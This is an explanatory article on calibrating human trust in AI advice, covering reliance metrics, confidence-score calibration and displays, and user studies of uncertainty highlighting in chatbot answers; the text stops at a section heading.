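# Trust calibration in human-AI collaboration: why interventions work unevenly

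## What calibrated trust in an AI means

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust in an AI and what the AI can do, both overall and case by case. It matters whenever a person gets advice from an AI but makes the final decision, such as when a dermatologist sees a program's verdict on a mole, a loan officer sees a risk score, or a student checks an answer with a chatbot. The advice is often right but sometimes wrong, and the person does best by accepting it only when it is right. This is difficult when right and wrong advice sound equally fluent and confident.

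Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have tried many ways to help people calibrate their trust in AI, such as showing them how confident the AI is, making them think before they accept its advice, and teaching them where it goes wrong. The results conflict, partly because of how researchers define and calculate trust. "Trust" may mean a feeling towards the AI, a habit of taking its advice, or an ability to spot its mistakes, and an intervention can change one of these without changing the others.

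### Misuse and disuse

The vocabulary predates chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) wrote about automation such as automatic landing systems in aircraft. They used "misuse" for overreliance on a machine, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly, and "disuse" for neglect of a machine that would have helped. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the operators will then perform. In their account, abuse can lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

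They observed that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because the designer forgot how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. About ten in every eleven alarms will then be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will be right most of the time but will miss the real faults.

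*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both too much and too little trust. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which undermined the benefits.

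Research on AI advice applies the distinction between too much and too little trust to individual decisions. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both.

### Trusting without following, and following without trusting

Some authors before Lee and See had treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the act of handing a task over. Lee and See organised these definitions using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Later researchers have widely adopted this definition. Reliance is the behaviour at the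 end of this sequence. With an AI adviser, it means following the advice, regardless of how the user feels about it.

Trust is an attitude that "guides, but does not completely determine" the behaviour of reliance, as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since a doctor who thinks highly of a diagnostic program may still rely on her own judgment if she trusts it more.

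Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the adviser's suggestion is the best option available. Another customer can, without contradiction, trust the adviser in general and decide that this particular suggestion is a mistake. Researchers in this field design interventions to help people treat AI as the second customer treats the adviser, thinking well of it but overruling it when it errs.

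People's questionnaire answers about trust and reliance are only loosely linked to how far they follow an AI's advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions with an AI's help and then fill in a trust questionnaire. Trust scores accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far the doctors moved towards the AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer but still moderate link: people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. All the dermatologists worked with an AI of the same accuracy, so the 5.8% figure describes differences between people, and a change in the AI itself might move trust and reliance together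 more strongly. Even so, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do, because an intervention that lowers users' stated trust may barely change their decisions.

### What it takes to be calibrated

The most obvious way trust can be miscalibrated is in its overall level. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe two other properties, resolution and specificity, which account for much of the difficulty with modern AI. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole.

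Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, whatever the question. It is actually right 99% of the time on spelling and 61% of the time on legal citations, and she asks about each equally often. Her expectation is correct on average, but it doesn't help her judge a citation, because she trusts it as much as a spelling. This is why the definition of trust calibration needs the words "case by case".

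Calibrated trust is an attitude, while appropriate reliance is a behaviour. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers nonetheless measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with the AI. Their deeper complaint is that judging whether trust matched the AI's quality requires knowing which advice was correct. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming, and an AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures her head. She followed correct advice and the decision still went badly, because the choice depended on more than the length of the path.

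That is a fair limit on the idea, and it applies to many of the decisions people now bring to chatbots. It matters less for the experiments, because experimenters choose questions with known answers, such as whether a lesion is malignant, which option is correct, or how many beans are in a jar. The results apply to decisions of that sort, and only by extension to the hiker's.

### The usual experiment

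In most experiments, the user answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. This routine comes from older research on human advice, where psychologists called the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used a version of this routine.

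The dermatology experiment is a typical case. Each doctor saw 24 images of skin lesions and rated each on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The doctor then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could move the slider. The researchers told the doctors beforehand that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings they had deliberately made wrong.

Researchers need the user's unaided first answer to distinguish errors the AI caused from errors the user would have made anyway. Suppose a physician sees an AI's verdict that a tumour is harmless, agrees, and is wrong. The AI may have misled her, or she might have made the same mistake without it. The first answer also identifies cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start. In those cases, a matching final answer does not show whether the user relied on the AI or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues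 therefore exclude all cases of initial agreement, and so does *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object to this routine in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because many people outside the laboratory see the AI's recommendation together with the problem and never form a separate view. People who have committed to an answer may also cling to it, which would make them look more self-reliant than they normally are. Bo and colleagues see the opposite danger in showing everything at once. Paid online participants with no stake in the task may accept the advice without scrutiny, which makes overreliance look worse than it is. Both worries are reasonable, and they mean that rates from one design cannot be applied directly to the other.

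### Four outcomes and three measures

When a person and an AI disagree on a question with two options, there are four possible outcomes. The dermatologists' counts show how often each occurred.

| First answer | AI's advice | What the user does | Outcome | Cases in Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Correct reliance on the AI | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance | 1,245 |
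| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Overreliance | 82 |

When a question has more than two options, the user and the AI can choose different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count switching from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, because the user gave up her own thinking and gained nothing.

Researchers turn the four counts into rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that the user follows:

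relative AI reliance = right advice followed ÷ (right advice followed + right advice rejected)

Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects:

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected ÷ (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice followed)

Both come from Schemmer and colleagues, and a perfect user would score 100% on each. Bo and colleagues combine them into a single figure, the appropriate reliance ratio:

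appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that the user follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, so the quality of the advice doesn't affect whether she follows it. A ratio above 1 means that she follows right advice at a higher rate than wrong advice, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

For the dermatologists, relative AI reliance was 139 out of 1,384, or 10%, and relative self-reliance was 487 out of 569, or 86%. These doctors mostly kept their own answers. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point with the AI's help, to 65%, although the AI was right in 79% of cases. Their counts give an appropriate reliance ratio of about 0.7, so on the rare occasions when they changed their answers, they chose poorly which advice to follow. The scoring may explain part of this, because a rating near the middle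 of the slider counted as wrong. A doctor could lose a right answer by moving to the middle, but had to move past the middle to correct a clearly wrong one.

Numerical questions need another measure, because a user can follow advice part of the way. Weight of advice is the distance the user moves towards the AI's figure, as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

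A user who first guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, receives an estimate of 600 from the AI and settles on 550 has a weight of advice of 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means she kept her first guess, 1 means she adopted the AI's figure, and a negative value means she moved away from it. Numerical advice can be wrong and still be worth taking. If the jar holds 856 beans, the AI's estimate of 600 is poor, but it is closer than her guess of 400.

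### Accepting less is different from judging better

An invented example shows what these measures can hide. A user and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The user accepts 80% of the AI's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. A warning that the AI makes mistakes then makes the user more cautious, and the two rates fall to 60% and 40%.

Suppose first that the AI is right in 75 of the 100 cases. Before the warning, the user accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives 70 correct final answers. After the warning, she accepts 45 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, which gives 60 correct final answers, ten fewer than before.

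If the AI is right in only 25 cases, the same warning raises her number of correct decisions from 50 to 60. Before the warning, she accepts 20 right answers and rejects 30 wrong ones. Afterward, she accepts 15 right answers and rejects 45 wrong ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (relative AI reliance) | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 40% |
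| Wrong advice rejected (relative self-reliance) | 40% | 60% |
| Gap between right and wrong advice accepted | 20 points | 20 points |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Correct final answers, AI right in 75 cases | 70 | 60 |
| Correct final answers, AI right in 25 cases | 50 | 60 |

The warning lowers the user's acceptance of advice by 20 points whether the advice is right or wrong, from 80% to 60% for right advice and from 60% to 40% for wrong advice. A researcher who looked only at overreliance would report a success, since the user now accepts a third less wrong advice. The appropriate reliance ratio also rises, from 1.33 to 1.5, because the same 20-point drop is proportionally larger for the smaller rate. But the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so by that measure the user is no better at telling right advice from wrong. If she became even more cautious and accepted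 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice, the ratio would reach 3. With the AI right in 75 of 100 cases, she would then get 45 answers correct, down from 70 before the warning.

The general rule is short. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, a the share of right advice accepted, and w the share of wrong advice accepted. Then

share of final answers correct = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

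If a warning lowers both a and w by the same amount d, the share correct changes by d × (1 − 2p). Accuracy therefore falls if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements, rises if it is right in fewer, and stays the same at exactly half. This matters for interpreting experiments, because experimenters often set the mix of good and bad advice themselves. Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often to see how people react to each, and they caution that their accuracy figures do not show how people would do with the real AI. A general drop in acceptance can look harmless under such a mix, but with an AI that is right in nine out of ten disagreements, a 20-point drop would lead to 16 fewer correct answers per hundred disagreements.

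The level of acceptance, meaning how much advice a user takes overall, is separate from discrimination, the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues draw the same line between the quantity and the quality of reliance, using ten two-option decisions and an AI that is right on seven. A user who accepts everything gets 70% correct, and one who rejects everything gets 30%. A user who accepts seven recommendations can get anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven. Accuracy can therefore rise merely because people accept more of a good AI's recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points but did not measurably improve people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

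This distinction resembles one in signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Raising a smoke alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more fires. Only a better sensor can reduce both errors. A warning label on AI advice may likewise change how readily people accept the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Better discrimination is harder to achieve, and sometimes it is impossible. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could notice, the best policy is to always accept its advice if it is better than the person on average, and never accept it if it is worse. Judging each case helps only when some of the errors can be noticed and the user is good at telling them from correct advice. In the example with the AI right in 75 cases, accepting all its advice would give 75 correct answers,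 more than the user got with or without the warning. If she rejects one piece of right advice in five, she must reject more than three pieces of wrong advice in five to do better than accepting everything.

### Three ways to help

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) sort attempts to improve trust calibration into three families by how each is meant to work.

Information provision means giving users confidence scores, marks on doubtful passages or explanations of the AI's reasoning along with its advice. The designers of these interventions expected that users who could see where the AI was unsure, or follow how it reached its answer, would slow down at the weak points and catch more errors there.

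Cognitive engagement makes the user think before accepting an AI's answer. A common tool is the cognitive forcing function, an interface step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as a delay or a requirement that users give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The rationale is that many people settle for a good-enough answer and never study an explanation, however clear it is, so the interface has to make them put in the effort.

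Skill development trains users before a task begins, with tutorials, practice or lessons about what AI systems get wrong. This training should correct users' mistaken expectations before they do harm. Bo and colleagues mention the assumption that a language model must be good at mathematics because it is a computer program.

Each family of interventions could plausibly help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but it could also just make them more or less willing to rely on all of it. Which happens depends partly on the user's background, the task and how the interface presents its information. Researchers call these factors moderators because they change the size or even the direction of an intervention's effect.

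## Showing users the AI's confidence score

The simplest way to provide information is to show a confidence score beside each answer, estimating how likely that answer is to be right. Many programs that sort cases into categories produce such a score as a by-product. For language models, *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes estimating confidence as an open research problem. Unlike a statement such as "this AI is 80% accurate", a confidence score varies from case to case. In principle, it gives users a reason to trust one answer more than another, which they need for trust with high resolution in Lee and See's sense.

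### The income-prediction experiment

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether showing an AI's confidence score helps people calibrate their trust in it. The 72 participants read short profiles of people and judged, with an AI's help, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers split participants into eight groups of nine and showed the AI's confidence to only some of the groups. They measured reliance by how often participants switched from their own answer to the AI's.

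People were more likely to follow the AI when its confidence score was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Their reliance therefore rose and fell with the AI's chance of being right, which is what trust calibration aims for. But overall, their decisions were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores.

The sample was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues offer a more interesting explanation, which is that people and the AI tended to get the same profiles wrong. When users saw a low score and relied on their own judgment instead, they were doing so on the profiles where their judgment was weakest. They were also less accurate than the AI overall, at about 65% compared with 75% when each worked alone.

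A confidence score can improve decisions only if it tracks whether the AI is correct, the user reads it correctly, and the user knows something useful about the cases where the AI is unsure. The income experiment seems to have failed on the third condition, while other experiments have had problems with the first two.

### What a good score is

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the share of answers that turn out to be right. When a calibrated model gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about 80% of those days. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns a 90% chance to events that happen only 70% of the time. Such a model is overconfident, as modern neural networks often are.

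The standard measure of this fault is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of right answers, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average score|

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still fail to help users choose which answers to accept. If an AI is right 75% of the time and attaches a score of 75% to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but users cannot tell from the score which answers are more likely to be right.

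A confidence score can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to be higher on the right ones, a property psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of a score that is 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. A user who knew this pattern could separate right from wrong perfectly, but one who took 99% at face value would accept every mistake.

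One way to measure sensitivity is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that is no better than chance gives 50%, and a perfect one gives 100%. Researchers call this figure the AUC, for "area under the curve".

### How people read the number

Calibrating a score does not ensure that people will act on it. Nizri and colleagues tested this with rain forecasts and loan decisions. In the first experiment, 150 people saw a forecast and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan. They could revise the rating after seeing the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay.

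Calibration reduced the rain model's expected calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, and the loan model's from 6.4 to 0.6. But people's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

Nizri and colleagues suspected that people misread probabilities, even accurate ones. They drew on prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The theory describes the perceived probability w(p) with this formula:

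w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the researchers' value of 0.71, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers ran the formula backwards, displaying about 90% when the calibrated probability was about 79% and expecting people to read it as 79%. Decisions then followed the predictions more closely in both experiments, but people's reported trust in the model did not change.

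This supports the correction less than it may seem to, because the researchers measured how closely decisions matched the model's predictions, not how many decisions were right. The corrected scores are also more extreme than the calibrated ones, and may have influenced people for that reason alone. Some users hardly respond to the number. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI systems answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

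Even a user who reads 60% as 60% must compare it with her own chance of being right. The AI's answer is worth taking if she would otherwise be guessing between two options, but not if she would be right 80% of the time on her own. She therefore needs to judge her own accuracy well, and seeing the AI's score can make her worse at this. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. For most users, this made their confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy.

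### When the user and the AI make the same mistakes

Overlapping errors can cancel the benefit of a well-calibrated confidence score. Suppose a user and an AI face 100 two-option questions. The AI gives 60 of its answers a score of 85%, and 51 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 60%, and 24 of those are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, and the AI gets 75 right in all. The user alone gets 65 right, as in the income experiment. She reasonably accepts the AI's answer when its score is 85% and uses her own when it is 60%.

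| | AI right | User right if errors are unrelated | User right if errors overlap | User right if errors fall in different places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions scored 85% | 51 | 39 | 45 | 33 |
| 40 questions scored 60% | 24 | 26 | 20 | 32 |
| All 100 questions, working alone | 75 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Final answers right under the rule | – | 77 | 71 | 83 |

If the user's errors are unrelated to the AI's, she gets 77 questions right, two more than the AI alone. If she is weakest where the AI is unsure, she gets 71, four fewer than if she had accepted every AI answer. If she is strongest where the AI is unsure, she gets 83. The AI, the score, her overall accuracy and her rule are the same in all three cases. Answering the doubtful questions herself helps only if she gets more than 24 of the 40 right.

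This kind of overlap is likely whenever the user and the AI work from the same evidence. For example, a profile with mixed signs of high and low income is hard for both to judge. But a doctor who can examine the patient, or a loan officer who has met the applicant, may have information that the AI lacks. A low score can then direct them to the cases where that information matters.

Li and Steyvers turned the calculation in the table's last row into a general formula. Its basic form is

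joint accuracy = share of cases left to the user × user's accuracy + share of cases left to the AI × AI's accuracy on those cases

The user leaves a case to the AI when the score is above a switch point, where the AI is as likely to be right as she is. The formula for their joint accuracy uses only the user's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the score's sensitivity. If the user is right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, their joint accuracy is 75% when the score can't distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and 79% when the score's AUC is 76%. A less accurate AI can help the same user more if its errors are easier to spot. An AI that is right only 70% of the time, but whose score has an AUC of 92%, would raise their joint accuracy to 83%.

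They then tested the idea with 110 people who watched coloured dots move across a screen and judged which colour was most common, with advice from AIs that differed in accuracy and sensitivity. Greater sensitivity led to better decisions, and in some comparisons people did better with the less accurate AI.

This version of the formula assumes that the user is equally good on every case, which was not true in the income experiment. It predicts a gain that can disappear if the user and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. Li and Steyvers point out that a user who knows nothing about the task should always accept the AI's answer, so the quality of the score makes no difference to her.

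### When the score is too high or too low

In the examples so far, the score was sound and the problems came from users. Two online experiments tested what happens when the score itself is wrong. Participants decided whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Without help, they were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Each experiment had 126 participants, with 42 in each group.

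In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photos without learning the correct answers, then did 30 more. They had trouble detecting that the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and mostly accepted its scores as accurate. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more right advice. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group with the calibrated scores.

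In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice photos whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether their answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. Most now recognised the fault in the scores, but their decisions did not improve. Among people with the overconfident AI, overreliance fell, but underreliance rose from 73% to 80% on the researchers' measure. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points, a gain not measurably different from the one without the warning. The gain was 7 points with the underconfident AI and 12.5 with the well-calibrated one.

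A sensible user of an overconfident AI would treat each confidence score as somewhat too high. Many participants instead trusted the AI's answers less, although those answers were as accurate as in the other groups. The general warning in the earlier invented example had a similar effect, as the user accepted less advice of both kinds without judging it any more accurately.

The wording of the message may have contributed to the fall in trust when the AI was overconfident. The explanation of overconfidence described an AI that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the one participants faced. But the wording cannot explain why trust also fell when the AI was underconfident. In that case, the message implied that the answers were more accurate than their confidence scores indicated, so participants should have trusted them more.

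### When high confidence goes with wrong answers

The city-photo experiments shifted the AI's average confidence up or down. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues made a more drastic change in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right on about 26%.

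The researchers called eight puzzles "calibrated" because the label showed high confidence when the AI was right or low confidence when it was wrong. Seven were "miscalibrated", with high confidence on a wrong answer or low confidence on a right one. The other five had a medium label. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

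The study also measured underreliance and overreliance. Its underreliance index is the ratio of how often people with a wrong first answer rejected correct advice to how often they accepted it. This ratio was 0.54 on the calibrated puzzles and 6.29 on the miscalibrated ones. The matching overreliance index rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Misplaced low confidence therefore did more to make people reject correct advice than misplaced high confidence did to make them abandon their own correct answers.

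The gap between 20 points and 2 shows how strongly people respond to the label, not how much accuracy a developer would gain by replacing an ordinary overconfident AI with a calibrated one. Calibration ordinarily describes many answers taken together, but Fregosi and colleagues sorted individual puzzles by whether taking the label at face value would lead to the right decision. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap, as they acknowledge.

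The experiment does show that people followed a label that was barely better than chance, helpful on eight puzzles and misleading on seven. Participants rated the AI's advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it was low (1.87). Their ratings differed much less between puzzles where the label was helpful (2.21) and those where it was misleading (2.09).

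However, Fregosi and colleagues and Nizri and colleagues both discuss earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI appears more confident than it should. This result is compatible with the other findings, because inflated scores can raise accuracy by getting people to accept more of a good AI's advice. With a worse AI or more trusting users, inflated scores would do harm. They also mislead users about how much they can rely on each answer.

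### Learning to correct a faulty score

Telling people about a faulty score did not help in the city-photo experiment, but practice can help. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common dot colour in a brief animation. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had judged it correctly.

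Accuracy rose between the first ten rounds and the last ten, from 62% to 86% with a standard confidence score, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

The researchers modelled this learning with two quantities, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to the score (w). If c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance of being right that the user infers from it, then

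log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

After each round, baseline trust (b) and sensitivity to the score (w) shift according to how far the user's expectation was from the result. With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. A user with those average values would at first take a score of 60% to mean that the AI had about a 70% chance of being right. After 50 rounds, she would take the same score to mean about a one in three chance. She would trust the AI less overall but pay more attention to its score, whereas the people in the city-photo experiment seem only to have trusted it less.

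The conditions for learning were unusually good. Feedback was immediate, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The city-photo participants, by contrast, had only ten rounds of feedback and also had to weigh their own opinions about the photos. Outside the laboratory, people may learn late or never whether an answer was right, and their trust can be slow to recover after a confident error.

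A fourth group in the same experiment saw a reversed score, which was high when the AI was likely to be wrong. This score carried as much information as the standard one, but accuracy in the last ten rounds reached only 69%, and 44% of the group never learned to use it. Most of the others worked out that they should trust the AI more when the score was low.

These results show that the information in the scores limits how much a confidence display can help. Developers can often correct overconfidence after training by rescaling the scores, and users with enough feedback can learn to make a similar correction. But neither correction adds information the scores lack. If an AI's scores are as high on its wrong answers as on its right ones, showing them gives users no way to tell which answers to reject.

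## Marking uncertainty inside a chatbot's answer

A chatbot usually answers in paragraphs, and one paragraph can contain a dozen claims, some accurate and some invented. A single confidence score suits an AI that gives a single verdict, but it doesn't show a chatbot's reader which sentence to look up. Researchers have therefore built displays that mark the doubtful steps or words, hoping that readers will check those parts and catch more errors.

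Villavicencio and colleagues compared such displays in an experiment with 192 people, mostly university graduates and none with a medical job. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. Each question appeared beside a written answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with linked sources and a Google search panel. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. The researchers split participants into four groups of 48. Everyone read the same answers, but one group saw uncertainty marked for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, one for each word, and one not at all.

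### How the researchers produced the scores

For the whole-answer score, the researchers prompted the model to give a percentage along with its answer and displayed it as a red bar labelled "uncertainty". For the step-level score, they had the model break its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. Participants saw these as a diagram of linked boxes.

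The word-level score came from the way the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The researchers took the probabilities of the tokens the model had written and combined them for each word:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

A word made up of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% has an uncertainty of about 29%. Participants saw the words shaded in red, darker for higher uncertainty, and could move a slider to show only the words above a chosen level.

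The first two numbers are the model's estimates of whether a claim is true, while the third measures how predictable the wording was. If "drug" and "medicine" would fit a sentence equally well, each may get a probability near 50% even when the fact is beyond doubt. A false sentence can also consist entirely of predictable words.

The three displays therefore differ in method and appearance as well as in level of detail. The researchers defend this on the grounds that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice. That is reasonable for a designer choosing among existing displays, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail.

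### More agreement, less checking, the same accuracy

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The increase was almost the same for right answers as for wrong ones.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
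| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the losses from agreeing more often with wrong answers offset the gains from agreeing more often with right ones. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same shift would have added nearly five correct answers per hundred.

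The rise in agreement was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the researchers tested about ten outcomes for each of three displays, so a few such results could occur by chance. The step-level result is more convincing because several measures support it. People who saw the diagram clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without it, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. The whole-answer score had no measurable effect on agreement or on how often people checked, though it made them slightly less confident in their own answers.

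Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check and felt less need for an outside one. One participant said they did not verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

Less checking did little harm in this experiment. People with the diagram accepted wrong answers about as often as people without it. Those with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. In the group without uncertainty scores, searching did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right. People with the diagram therefore seem to have skipped searches mostly when the answer was correct. They may also have lost little by skipping the links, which the model had supplied and some of which participants said were broken or irrelevant.

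The same habit could do more harm where sources are good and people already check less. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. The experiment's participants, by contrast, had a search panel next to every answer and knew they were being studied.

### Were the scores overconfident or the questions too hard?

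The researchers offer two explanations for why accuracy did not improve. The scores may have been overconfident, which would have made them little help to readers. Or the questions may have been so hard that people could not find the errors even when they looked.

The whole-answer scores in the paper's appendix do not fit the first explanation well. The displayed uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% on three of the four right answers. In 11 of the 12 possible pairings of a wrong answer with one of these three right answers, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty. A participant who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have been correct on five of these seven questions.

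Seven answers are too few to show how good the model's scores are in general. But the scores participants saw were useful, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Some complained that they didn't know how the AI had arrived at the percentage. Others may have misread it, though the experiment did not test this. AI systems display confidence more often than uncertainty, so a reader in a hurry could take "87%" as a good sign.

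An earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), helps assess the second explanation. It drew on the same collection of medical questions and also used an AI that was right on four questions out of eight. One group never saw the AI's answers and reported searching the web on 93% of the questions. This group got 74.2% right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without expressed uncertainty. On the questions the AI got wrong, the difference was much larger, 64.7% compared with 33.0%.

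Questions of this kind are therefore hard, but people with a search engine can sometimes answer them. The greater obstacle seems to be a fluent wrong answer, which discourages people from searching and affects how they interpret what they find. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, for example, the AI wrongly stated that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug spironolactone for acne. One of the sources listed under this answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means use without such approval.

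### What readers infer from unmarked words

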